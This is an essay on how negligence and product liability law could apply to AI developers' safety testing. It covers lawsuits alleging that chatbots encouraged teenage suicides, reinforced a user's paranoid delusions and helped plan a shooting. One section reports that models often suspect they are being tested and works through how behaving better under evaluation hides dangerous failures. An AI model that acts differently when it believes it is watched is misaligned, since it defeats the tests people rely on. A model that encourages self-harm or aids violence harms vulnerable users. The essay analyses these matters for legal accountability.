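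But courts can't easily defer to a profession's practice until that practice is settled. Doctors have licences, shared training and long experience of which treatments work. By contrast, Choi himself says that long-standing efforts to define reasonable software development have produced sharp divisions and little evidence that any approach is safer than the others. He is somewhat more hopeful about AI, because a fairly small community builds commercial systems with similar methods.

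In a small field, if each of half a dozen laboratories counts as a separate school of thought, each can excuse its conduct by pointing to its own habits. The ordinary standard of reasonable care therefore seems better for now. It already lets a developer call experts to defend an unusual method, and it lets a jury disagree with them.

### "We tested it and it passed"

The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI's chatbot encouraged his suicide. In its answer to the lawsuit, which Ramakrishnan quotes, OpenAI said that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including for risks to users' mental health, and that the model "passed that testing". The family alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to launch a day before Google's Gemini.

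If OpenAI's account is right, it is in a better position than Buick, which had not tested the wheel. But passing a test is good evidence of care only if the test could have revealed the problem. If testers asked isolated questions about suicide, they might miss a failure that develops over months of conversation. A jury would also want to know who set the passing score and why.

Evaluators reported in 2026 that advanced models often suspect they are being tested. Suppose a model would give a dangerous answer in one of every thousand real conversations with suicidal users, but recognises nine in ten test conversations and gives no dangerous answers in those. Its measured failure rate would be one in 10,000, and a company that ran 10,000 test conversations would have about a 37% chance of seeing no failures. If the model recognised none of the tests, the company would expect about ten failures.

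A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't prove that it behaves differently, and a jury should judge OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o by what developers knew in 2024. A developer releasing a model now can't as easily claim it was unaware of the problem. Reasonable care probably requires it to make test conversations resemble real ones and to check whether the model behaves worse when it shows no sign of suspicion. The developer should also watch for failures after release, because the model has less reason to think that conversations with real users are tests.

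### Can reasonable care mean not releasing a model?

A developer may have no test or fix that would make a model safe enough. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, argues that negligence law handles this situation badly. When the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to ask similarly narrow questions about whether AI companies used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it was reasonable to build such a system at all.

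In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil adds that some failures come from behaviour that "current science cannot predict or prevent". He argues that negligence then "has no purchase" because a court can't name a reasonable precaution the developer should have taken.

Ramakrishnan replies that the developer could have declined to release the model. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court described a drug maker's duty as ranging from giving a warning to keeping the drug off the market. A company breaches that duty if it sells a drug it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. He also cites *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball outside the ground. Lord Reid said that if people couldn't play cricket there without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all.

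These cases support the principle, but they also show that such a claim may be hard to win. The cricket club won because the Lords thought the chance of hitting anyone was very small. A model that helps millions of people is also unlike a drug that nobody should take. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that American judges can even rule that a company had no duty if the claimant's only complaint is that it made a product.

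He doubts that many would do so after a model had encouraged a child to kill himself, because society has not accepted that risk as it has the ordinary risks of driving. He has found no case in which a developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. He thinks that argument would invite punitive damages (extra damages for outrageous conduct).

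Ramakrishnan has the better view of which questions the law allows courts to ask, though Weil may well be right about which ones they will usually ask. It should be easier to argue that a developer ought to have waited than that it should never have released the model. Suppose a three-month delay would cost the company and its users $50 million but give engineers time to remove a 1% chance of a $10 billion harm. The expected harm is $100 million, twice the cost of waiting, so Hand's formula favours the delay. Limiting early access to vetted customers might prevent much of the harm at a lower cost.

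### Proving carelessness

An injured person may have a good claim but little evidence of what the developer did wrong. The developer holds the records of its testing, and a claimant may need an expert to explain them. Ramakrishnan points out that many independent testers used to work for the leading AI companies and still depend on them for access to models. These testers may be reluctant to testify against the companies.

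The doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") sometimes lets a jury infer negligence from the type of accident that occurred. If a barrel falls from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, a jury may infer that someone inside was careless without knowing who let go of it. One version of the doctrine requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. A more flexible version in the *Restatement (Third)* requires the accident to be of a type ordinarily caused by the negligence of a class of people that includes the defendant. Ramakrishnan prefers the flexible version for AI, because control does little to distinguish careless developers from careful ones.

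Ramakrishnan proposes building on it with a "behavioral malfunction doctrine". A claimant who proved that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury, which could find the developer careless without further evidence of breach. Many states already have a similar rule for obvious malfunctions in product liability. Courts could define a malfunction as seriously harmful behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, or as behaviour that violates a clear expectation of safety. He thinks a chatbot that drives a user to suicide by encouraging it would meet both definitions. The claimant would still have to prove that the chatbot's behaviour caused the death.

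One worry is that claimants would stop looking for evidence of corporate carelessness, evidence that can alert regulators and the public to a danger. Ramakrishnan answers that claimants would still have a reason to look, because evidence of outrageous conduct can bring much larger damages. He also thinks it is unfair to make an injured person with a good claim pay for an investigation that mainly benefits others.

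The number of conversations is a more serious difficulty. A chatbot that has a billion conversations a week and goes badly wrong in one in ten million will produce a hundred terrible conversations every week, even if its developer tested it very well. A barrel falling into the street is therefore stronger evidence of carelessness than one terrible conversation, and a jury should hear how often the failure happens and what the developer did to find it.

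Ramakrishnan also describes a more aggressive version of his doctrine, in which the developer would lose unless it proved it had taken reasonable care. This rule could be harsh on a careful developer whose model failed once in ten million conversations. It is easier to defend when the developer kept no proper record of its tests, because the injured person could not have kept one.

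## Is failing to test a product unlawful in itself?

American manufacturers have a duty to test what they sell, but most courts won't let anyone sue over a failure to test alone. An injured person has to show that the product was defective or lacked a proper warning, and the failure to test can then help explain why. Judges describe the rule so differently that lawyers can quote some of them in favour of a duty to test and others against it.

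### Courts that expected manufacturers to test

Clarence Borel worked with asbestos insulation from 1936 to 1969. He developed asbestosis and then a cancer called mesothelioma, and he died before his case against the manufacturers came to trial. None of the manufacturers had ever tested how their products affected the workers who used them, or checked whether those workers were breathing more dust than the limit industrial hygienists had suggested in 1947.

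In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a damages verdict of about $79,000. Judge Wisdom, writing for the court, held manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert. They must keep up with scientific research and, above all, have "a duty to test and inspect" what they make. They must do research in proportion to the danger, and can't simply wait for others to warn of it.

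The asbestos studies that Wisdom reviewed show that a poorly timed test can be badly misleading. A 1945 survey of insulation workers in navy shipyards found only three cases of asbestosis and concluded that the work was relatively safe. But 95% of those workers had done the work for less than ten years, and the disease generally takes ten to twenty-five years to appear. A 1965 study of 1,522 insulation workers found signs of it in almost half of them.

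Another federal appeals court dealt with inadequate testing in the same year. Clifton Hoffman took the drug Aralen for a skin disease for about eight years and became legally blind. Aralen's makers had run only three animal studies that lasted more than a year. The rat study included no special examination of the retina. Hoffman's expert said the monkey study tested Aralen and aspirin together and so couldn't show what Aralen did alone. The cat study began in 1968, after Hoffman had stopped taking the drug.

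In *Hoffman v. Sterling Drug, Inc.* (1973), Judge Biggs rejected the makers' argument that they couldn't have been careless in failing to look for a link that nobody suspected. Doctors had been writing to the company about patients' eyesight since 1956. A scientist who had produced retinal damage in rats in the 1960s testified that such studies had been feasible ten years earlier. Biggs quoted an opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who would not have accepted an unforeseen hazard as an excuse from anyone who had not used "foresight appropriate to his enterprise".

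The court upheld the finding of liability but ordered a new trial on the amount of damages. The jury had also heard that the makers gave poor warnings and promoted the drug for a use that regulators had not approved, so the verdict didn't depend on testing alone. Judge Hastie, writing separately in *Hoffman*, thought the evidence of inadequate testing was enough to support the verdict.

Mariann Hopkins won much more from Dow Corning after her silicone breast implants ruptured. The company had given a task force less than five months to get the new implant to market, and its longest study of possible health effects lasted 80 days. In a study of four dogs, the implants seemed to work well after six months, but the surrounding tissue was inflamed after two years. The company left out the bad results when it published the study. In *Hopkins v. Dow Corning Corp.* (1994), Judge Hug upheld $840,000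 in compensation and $6.5 million in punitive damages. Inadequate testing was an important part of the evidence, but Hopkins had sued for fraud, breach of warranty and strict product liability, not for failure to test.

Courts that discuss a duty to test usually demand more testing of more dangerous products. Bruce calls this a sliding scale in *Avoiding product liability claims* (1995) and traces it to *Nicklaus v. Hughes Tool Co.* (1969), a helicopter-crash case that the manufacturer won because it had tested thoroughly. In another of his examples, a company had tested a ship's boom by hanging a dead weight from it. A court still found the company liable because X-raying the boom, or tapping it with metal while an expert listened, would have revealed the flaw.

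### Why most courts reject a separate claim

Courts most often cite Judge Renner's reasoning in *Kociemba v. G.D. Searle & Co.* (1989), a case about a contraceptive device. Manufacturers test products to discover dangers, and when they discover one, they should change the design, change the manufacturing process or warn people. Skipping a test can therefore hurt someone only if it leads the company to sell a product that is badly designed, badly made or sold without an adequate warning. Suppose a company never crash-tests a child's car seat, but the seat is excellent and its instructions are clear. If a child is hurt in a crash so violent that no seat could have helped, testing the seat would not have prevented the injury.

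The outcome of *Oxford v. Foster Wheeler* (2009) depended on this rule. A jury blamed a boiler maker for failing to test but also found no design defect. A California appeals court threw out the verdict because the two findings were inconsistent.

Some courts don't recognize failure to test as a separate claim. In *Viguers v. Philip Morris USA* (2003), a smoker's widower sued a cigarette company, and a Pennsylvania appeals court held that negligent failure to test is "not a viable cause of action". The state's highest court affirmed in 2005 in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons. In *Rodriguez v. Stryker* (2012), a federal appeals court applying Tennessee law held that a testing claim over a pain pump "collapses into the failure-to-warn claim". It added that companies don't have to test for risks that neither they nor the medical community had reason to suspect.

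The leading list of these decisions, compiled by a defence lawyer who blogs as Bexis, contains 151 rulings, the latest from September 2025. Bexis includes only rulings that reject a separate claim for failure to test, so the list can't show how often courts disagree. In many of the rulings, trial judges were following earlier decisions from the same state. Some are also less favourable to manufacturers than their inclusion suggests. For example, in *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare* (1998), Massachusetts's highest court rejected a separate testing claim but still upheld the verdict for the patient. Even so, an AI developer could reasonably expect to defeat such a claim, because courts in so many states have rejected it.

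Claimants can usually still tell the jury about the missing test. In *Schulze v. Ethicon, Inc.* (2023), Judge Kimball dismissed a patient's separate claims that the makers of a surgical mesh had failed to test it and to monitor it after sale, but he let her use evidence of both failures to support her claims about the design and the warnings. He also criticised her for not explaining what testing the makers should have done or how its absence had injured her. Someone suing an AI developer would therefore do well to name a specific evaluation and explain what it would have found.

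Put this way, the two groups of cases are mostly compatible. When Wisdom wrote about a duty to test, he was explaining what the asbestos companies should have known and warned about, which is consistent with Renner's reasoning. The cases conflict over dangers that nobody had yet discovered.

The two groups lead to the same result when an untested AI system has hurt nobody. If a company released a medical chatbot without evaluating it, and the chatbot happened to give good advice for ten years, no user could claim damages for the missing tests.

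### Proving that the test would have helped

An injured person must still link the injury to the missing test. In *Jones v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1985), which is on Bexis's list, a California court refused to presume that the studies a drug company had skipped would have shown that its contraceptive caused the claimant's illness. Weil prefers strict liability partly because of this problem.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the rules of proof when applying them strictly would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is careless because it makes a certain type of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that this version of the rule may be unusually generous to claimants. It also applies less clearly to a missing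 test than to, for example, an overdose, because a test reduces the danger only if the company acts on the result.

Claimants against AI developers may have one advantage over patients suing drug companies. A new long-term drug study takes years, whereas an expert with access to the model might be able to run the evaluation the developer didn't run in days. The developer would need to have kept the version that caused the injury, and a court would need to order access to it.

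### Three kinds of defect

Product liability law recognises three kinds of defect, and evaluation results matter differently to each. A manufacturing defect makes one unit different from what its maker intended, as with the snail in the bottle of ginger beer. A design defect is a danger built into every unit. A warning defect is a failure to tell people enough about a risk.

Manufacturing defects should be fairly rare in AI because computers copy files exactly. A claimant might still allege one if a damaged file or a faulty server made a chatbot behave differently from the version its developer had approved. Running the same tests on the approved version and the one in use could reveal the difference.

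Courts use two main tests for design defects, which Justice Panelli summarised in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991). The consumer-expectations test asks whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or foreseeable way. The risk-utility test asks whether the benefits of the design outweigh its dangers.

Jurors don't need a technical benchmark to decide that ordinary people expect a homework chatbot not to encourage a child to hurt himself. Proof of careful testing helps the developer relatively little here, because the jury judges how the chatbot performed. Evaluation results are more useful under the risk-utility test, which often involves comparing the product with a safer alternative.

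Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 8 of every 1,000 test conversations with distressed users. Different standing instructions would reduce this to 1 in 1,000, but the chatbot would also refuse 2% of harmless requests instead of 1%. Testing both versions would show that a safer design was possible, how much less dangerous advice it would have given, and how many more harmless requests it would have refused. This kind of evidence could be much cheaper to produce for AI than for cars, where a claimant may have to build and crash a prototype to compare two designs.

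States differ on what the claimant and the company must each prove. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* generally requires the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Pennsylvania's highest court declined to adopt that Restatement, according to Duane Morris' *Pa. Supreme Court adopts new standards for strict liability claims*, though two justices would have adopted its alternative-design requirement. In California, the claimant must first prove that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. Under the standard jury instruction that Ramakrishnan quotes, the company then loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A developer without test results would struggle to prove that, so California's rule gives developers a good reason to test, though it doesn't require them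 to.

Ramakrishnan worries that asking jurors about design will confuse them, because developers discover a model's weights through training and do not design them in the ordinary sense. An injured person may think that better testing would have exposed a dangerous tendency, even if they have no complaint about the developer's instructions to the model. The standard negligence instruction lets jurors consider that claim directly. He quotes the legal scholar Catherine Sharkey, who answers that a developer's choices about training data and testing can support a product liability claim. She seems right about choices that would have produced a safer model. But if the only realistic precaution was to test the model and hold it back, or to have employees watch for misuse, looking for a better design is rather artificial.

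### Was the danger "known or knowable"?

Carl Anderson, an electrician, said that asbestos made him ill at a naval shipyard where he worked from 1941 to 1976. He sued several manufacturers under strict liability, partly for failing to warn him. In *Anderson*, California's Supreme Court held that manufacturers may defend against a failure-to-warn claim with evidence that nobody could have known about the danger when they sold their products. Even under strict liability, they must warn only of risks that were known or discoverable with the scientific knowledge available when they made or distributed the product. Justice Panelli wrote that excluding the evidence would make a manufacturer "the virtual insurer of its product's safe use".

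The rule doesn't protect a company that ignores published science. It is less clear whether a risk is knowable if nobody has discovered it but a new test would have revealed it. In *Valentine v. Baxter* (1999), which Bexis quotes, a California appeals court refused to hold an implant manufacturer liable for not running long-term tests that might have gone beyond what the scientific community knew or could have known. Bexis argues that a wider duty would let every claimant claim in hindsight that more testing would have revealed the danger in time. *Hoffman* is more favourable to claimants, because Biggs let a jury decide whether the company should have discovered the eye damage before anyone had proved the connection.

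The narrow approach, which counts a risk as knowable only after somebody has published it, works badly for a new AI model. Outside scientists usually can't study the model before release, so they don't know its particular failures. The developer would then have no duty to warn about a flaw that its own routine tests would have found.

It would be more sensible to treat a flaw as knowable if there was some reason to look for it and methods available at release would have revealed it. Hoffman could point to the doctors' letters as the reason and the feasible animal studies as the method. Bexis's worry about hindsight would then have much less force, because the claimant would have to identify a method that existed at the time. For example, a tendency to encourage suicide would count as knowable if a common test at release would have caught it, but not if researchers could detect it only with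 a technique invented a year later.

A vague warning may not be enough. Borel had known for years that asbestos dust was bad for him, but he never realised it could kill him. Wisdom wrote that insulation workers had a right to decide whether to expose themselves to the risk, which they couldn't do without knowing how serious it was. If a developer knows, or should know, that its chatbot sometimes reinforces users' delusions, a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes has a similar weakness.

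### Monitoring and warning after the sale

Some American courts also require sellers to warn about dangers that emerge after a sale. Under section 10 of the product liability Restatement, a seller must warn if a reasonable seller would. The duty applies when the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, can identify people who are probably unaware of it, and can reach them with a warning they can act on. The risk must also be serious enough to justify the effort of warning them.

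In 2010, a Pennsylvania appeals court imposed a duty to warn after sale on drug makers, though the state's courts had refused to recognise such a duty in earlier cases. According to Montgomery McCracken's *Pennsylvania appellate court adopts negligent design and post sale duty to warn*, the duty lasts as long as the drug is on the market and covers side effects that the maker knows or has reason to know about. Courts in Utah and North Carolina, however, have rejected separate claims for failing to monitor a product after sale. A failure to monitor, like a failure to test, may therefore help show what a company should have known, but it usually can't support a claim by itself.

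A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers could meet the conditions in section 10 quite easily. It often has users' contact details, can put a warning on their screens and can look for signs of trouble in their conversations. A developer that has published a model's weights can post a notice but may not know who downloaded them.

The line between selling a product and dealing with it afterwards is also less clear for a hosted chatbot. A car maker sells a car once, whereas a chatbot company keeps supplying its model and may change it every few weeks. A claimant could argue that each update, or even each conversation, is a new distribution. If so, the company couldn't rely on what it knew at launch, because a risk that was unknowable then might have become knowable since. An update can also introduce new failures, so test results for the old version may be poor evidence of how the new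 one behaves.

### Is software a product?

Strict product liability developed around physical goods, and courts have generally not applied it to services. A patient suing a surgeon over a bad operation has to prove carelessness, but a patient injured by a defective scalpel may not have to. Software sold in identical copies looks like a product, while an online subscription that the company constantly maintains looks more like a service. A chatbot's answers can also resemble advice or the contents of a book.

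In *Winter*, the mushroom case, the court declined to treat the ideas in a book as a product. It distinguished navigation charts for pilots, which other courts had treated as products because people use them as technical tools. It suggested that faulty software might be similar to the charts. A chatbot can be a technical tool when it calculates a dose of medicine and more like an author when it discusses philosophy. Ramakrishnan finds the law unsettled, with recent rulings split on whether apps and online platforms are products.

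The usual reasons for strict product liability apply fairly well to mass-market AI. California's Supreme Court adopted the doctrine in 1963 so that manufacturers would bear the cost of injuries from defective products, rather than the injured people who were "powerless to protect themselves". Chatbot users can't inspect a model's weights, just as Mrs Donoghue couldn't see through the dark glass of her bottle.

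Even if AI systems are products, product liability requires a commercial sale or distribution, so it doesn't cover stolen weights or in-house models. It also doesn't cover a model that a developer gives privately to an outside tester, even if the developer failed to check the tester's security and an employee there steals the model.

Free releases are harder to classify. The Restatement covers companies that give products away to promote other business, so it might cover a company that publishes a model's weights to attract customers to its paid services. Courts could extend the doctrine to non-commercial releases too, as California's did for companies that lease goods. But Ramakrishnan warns that, because product liability can reach everyone in the chain of distribution, a hobbyist who built a free app on an open model might have to pay for a defect that the original developer should have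 caught.

Calling AI a product could make it harder to sue over poor testing. In Utah, as Kimball explained, a negligence claim about a product has to allege a defect in its design, manufacture or warnings. If a court treated a chatbot as a service, an injured user would have to prove carelessness, but could argue directly that a reasonable company would have tested it before putting it online.

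## What have courts decided in cases about AI systems?

No American court is known to have decided, after a trial, that a chatbot's developer was careless because it tested too little. By early December 2026, judges had let several lawsuits against chatbot companies go ahead, and the best-known one had settled. Juries had found against Tesla over its driver-assistance software, and against Meta and YouTube over the design of their platforms.

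Most of what newspapers report about these cases comes from complaints, in which claimants set out what they hope to prove. The defendant can respond by asking the judge to dismiss the case. The judge then assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid legal claim. If they would, the case can move to discovery, when the claimant can demand documents and question employees under oath. This stage matters a great deal in disputes about testing because the developer holds the records. A trial decides what happened, but most cases settle before trial.

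### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind the app, as well as individual developers and Google (WUFT, 2025).

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed, including a wrongful death claim, but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress (Bloomberg Law, *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide*, 2025).

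Florida law imposes a duty of care on anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk of harm to others. Conway accepted that Garcia had alleged enough to establish this duty, because the company had created such a risk by releasing the app to the public and could control that risk. Conway thus applied the ordinary duty of care to a chatbot company, but only by assuming that Garcia's account was true. She didn't decide how much testing the duty required.

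Character Technologies also argued that its chatbot was a service, not a product. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that Conway treated it as a product for Garcia's claims because they concerned specific design features. One of those features was the app's failure to check users' ages. A claimant can prove that an age check is missing just by opening the app, but proving that a model tends to encourage suicide after weeks of conversation is much harder, so evidence about testing would matter more there.

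In January 2026, the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, as had families with similar cases in other states. They didn't publish the terms. Because of the settlement, no jury will consider what Character Technologies should have tested, and no appeals court will review Conway's ruling. Other judges may find her reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the California cases

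The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death contains the most detailed public allegations about rushed safety testing. His parents allege in their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, bypassed safety protocols to bring forward the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. They also allege that employees overrode recommendations to delay the launch, and that investors pressed for speed knowing this would shorten testing. The parents haven't yet identified these employees and investors, and they have to prove all of these allegations.

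They make more specific allegations about OpenAI's instructions to the model. When ChatGPT first came out, they say, OpenAI had it refuse outright to discuss self-harm. Five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly replaced this rule with instructions to let users feel heard, never change the subject or quit the conversation, and not encourage self-harm. In February 2025, it allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. According to the complaint, Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and his messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold.

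That increase doesn't prove that the new instructions made his condition worse, because it may have been deteriorating anyway. But OpenAI could have tested the effect of the new instructions by giving the model the same long conversations with a distressed teenager under both the old and new versions and comparing its answers. A jury would find a claim about that specific test easier to assess than a general complaint that OpenAI should have tested more.

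The Raines allege defective design and inadequate warnings, under both strict liability and negligence. They also sue for unfair competition and for Adam's death. They haven't brought a separate claim for failure to test, which is sensible because courts have often rejected such claims.

In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied responsibility. It relied on its tests of GPT-4o and said that Adam had broken its terms of use, that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If he would have died anyway, the family's claim fails on causation. The referrals are less clearly helpful to OpenAI, because they suggest that the system repeatedly detected that Adam was in danger, and a jury may ask why the conversations continued.

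In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve lawsuits against OpenAI, including this one, so that a single judge could manage them. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) paused the cases until that judge was appointed and barred further challenges to the complaints in the meantime. OpenAI had supported coordination and the Raines had opposed it. In the petition, claimants in the first eight cases alleged that OpenAI had distributed ChatGPT "without reasonable safety testing and guardrails". By early December 2026, no ruling had been reported on whether the allegations in the coordinated cases amounted to valid claims.

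Four of those eight cases also rely on negligence per se, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The claimants say OpenAI violated a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. This argument doesn't fit a complaint about testing very well, because carelessly skipping a test isn't the deliberate act that the law prohibits.

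### Lyons v. OpenAI

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. He had spent hundreds of hours talking to GPT-4o, which allegedly reinforced his belief that people close to him were spying on him and trying to kill him. The executor of Adams's estate sued OpenAI in California state court, and that case is one of the twelve. Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court over his suicide.

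OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal case in favour of the state one. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he refused in April 2026 because he had "substantial doubt" that the state proceedings would resolve everything in the federal case. He didn't rule on whether OpenAI owed Soelberg a duty or had tested its model adequately, and there is no report of a later ruling on either question.

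One of Seeborg's reasons is still relevant to testing. A failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the defendant knew about, and he pointed out that these may differ for suicide and violence towards others. Suppose a developer's tests had shown that its model sometimes discussed suicide too freely, but nobody had tested how it responded to a user who thought his mother was poisoning him. The results would help Soelberg's estate more than his mother's. They would also do little to show that the developer had been careful about paranoid users.

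### Did OpenAI have to warn the police?

In April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student, who has pleaded not guilty. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, sued OpenAI in federal court. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, she alleges that Ikner asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest. She says OpenAI should have built in guardrails to alert someone when police might need to investigate a specific plan. A survivor brought a second suit in August 2026, which Sutton (2026) describes in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*.

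OpenAI asked the court in September 2026 to dismiss Joshi's case. It argued that it couldn't have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. No ruling had been reported by early December.

The argument about warnings could succeed without ending the case. A duty to call the police is an affirmative duty, like the therapist's in *Tarasoff*, and courts rarely impose such duties. But Joshi also claims negligence, defective design and negligent entrustment, as Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT* notes. These claims can rest on ChatGPT's alleged help, which is OpenAI's own conduct. Foreseeability is still a problem for them, because many students ask when the student union is busy in order to avoid a lunch queue. Joshi's case would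 be much stronger if the earlier messages would have alarmed a careful reader, because OpenAI could have tested whether its model kept helping as a conversation moved from grievances to guns to crowds.

OpenAI knew more in a later case. In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relies largely on TechCrunch's reporting, says that OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in June 2025 after she described scenarios involving gun violence. Employees debated telling the police and decided not to. She later opened a second account. Victims, their families and the province have sued.

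In December 2026 OpenAI sought dismissal of these suits too. It argued that it doesn't have the duty of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens "a readily identifiable person". That distinction is reasonable if she never named a target, but it doesn't rebut the complaint that OpenAI should have done more to stop a banned user from coming back. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had refused her requests more than 1,800 times. A court can't tell whether that is a good record without knowing how many dangerous requests ChatGPT answered.

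### Section 230

Chatbot companies have two possible defences that could end a case no matter how poor their testing was. One is section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a customer posts a false and damaging review of a restaurant, for instance, the restaurant generally has to sue the customer, not the review site.

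The first difficulty for a chatbot company is that the statute doesn't protect content the company helped to create or develop, and the company's own model writes the answers. The company could reply that its model only recombines other people's writing, or that the user's prompts drew the answer out. This might work for a chatbot that copies a passage from a website, but it is a poor description of an original message to a teenager about his own suicide. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the statute wouldn't protect AI-generated content, but the Court didn't decide the question.

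Social media companies have a stronger case for protection under section 230 because their users write most of the posts. Even so, courts have let some claims about design proceed. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents alleged that a Snapchat feature showing users how fast they were travelling had encouraged their sons to drive at more than 100 miles an hour before a fatal crash. A federal appeals court held that section 230 didn't bar the claim, because Snap's duty to design a reasonably safe product had nothing to do with editing or removing posts.

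In November 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers took a similar approach to a large group of federal cases about teenagers and social media. The companies asked her to dismiss the whole complaint under section 230 and the First Amendment. In *ECF 430 Order granting and denying in part*, she considered each alleged defect separately. She allowed claims about weak age checks and parental controls, but held that section 230 barred claims about endless feeds and algorithms that recommend other people's posts. More recently, a California judge tentatively ruled that section 230 did not require dismissing the state's suit against TikTok, according to Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026).

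These decisions suggest that a claim about testing a chatbot should usually survive. A court can require a company to check its own model's answers without making the company responsible for what strangers post. But no court is known to have decided this question in a case about a death linked to a chatbot. In *Garcia*, Character Technologies based its motion on the First Amendment instead.

### The First Amendment

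The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, and an award of damages by a court can count as a restriction. Character Technologies argued that Garcia's claims would punish speech that its users had a right to receive. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights. She wasn't prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The defendants, she wrote, had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", a passage that Futurism quotes. (An LLM, or large language model, is the type of system behind modern chatbots.)

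FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, supported an immediate appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). Conway declined to certify the appeal in July 2025, and after the settlement there was nothing left to appeal.

Her doubt about whether the output is speech may not last. If a state banned chatbots from criticising its governor, most people would see a free-speech problem, even though nobody had written the criticism. Users have an interest in reading what a chatbot produces, and the developer makes many choices about its output. Other courts may well conclude that the First Amendment gives chatbot output some protection.

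That wouldn't necessarily defeat the families. Courts have long allowed people to sue over fraud and other wrongs committed entirely with words. The defence should also be weaker against claims about safeguards than against claims about ideas. A company required to check ages, or to test how its model responds to a suicidal child, would still be largely free to discuss suicide with adults. Gonzalez Rogers drew a similar line in the social media cases. She let claims about age checks proceed but held that the First Amendment protected the platforms' choices about when to notify users of the platforms' own content.

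The defence would be strongest in a case like the one that Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the claimants, announced in October. Mathias Habib killed himself at fifteen. His lawyers say he had no history of mental illness, and they allege that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering and death was freedom. Philosophers and religious writers have said similar things for centuries, so a court would find it awkward to rule that a particular pessimistic answer was defective. It could more comfortably ask whether OpenAI should have tested how such conversations affect children before allowing children to have them.

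Joshi has also told the Florida court that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The case may produce the next ruling on this First Amendment defence.

### What juries have decided

The largest verdict so far concerned a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla with its Autopilot system engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

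In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), a federal jury in Miami found Tesla liable for defective design and failure to warn. The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and did too little to make sure they were paying attention. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver, McGee, and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, so Tesla would have to seek relief from an appeals court.

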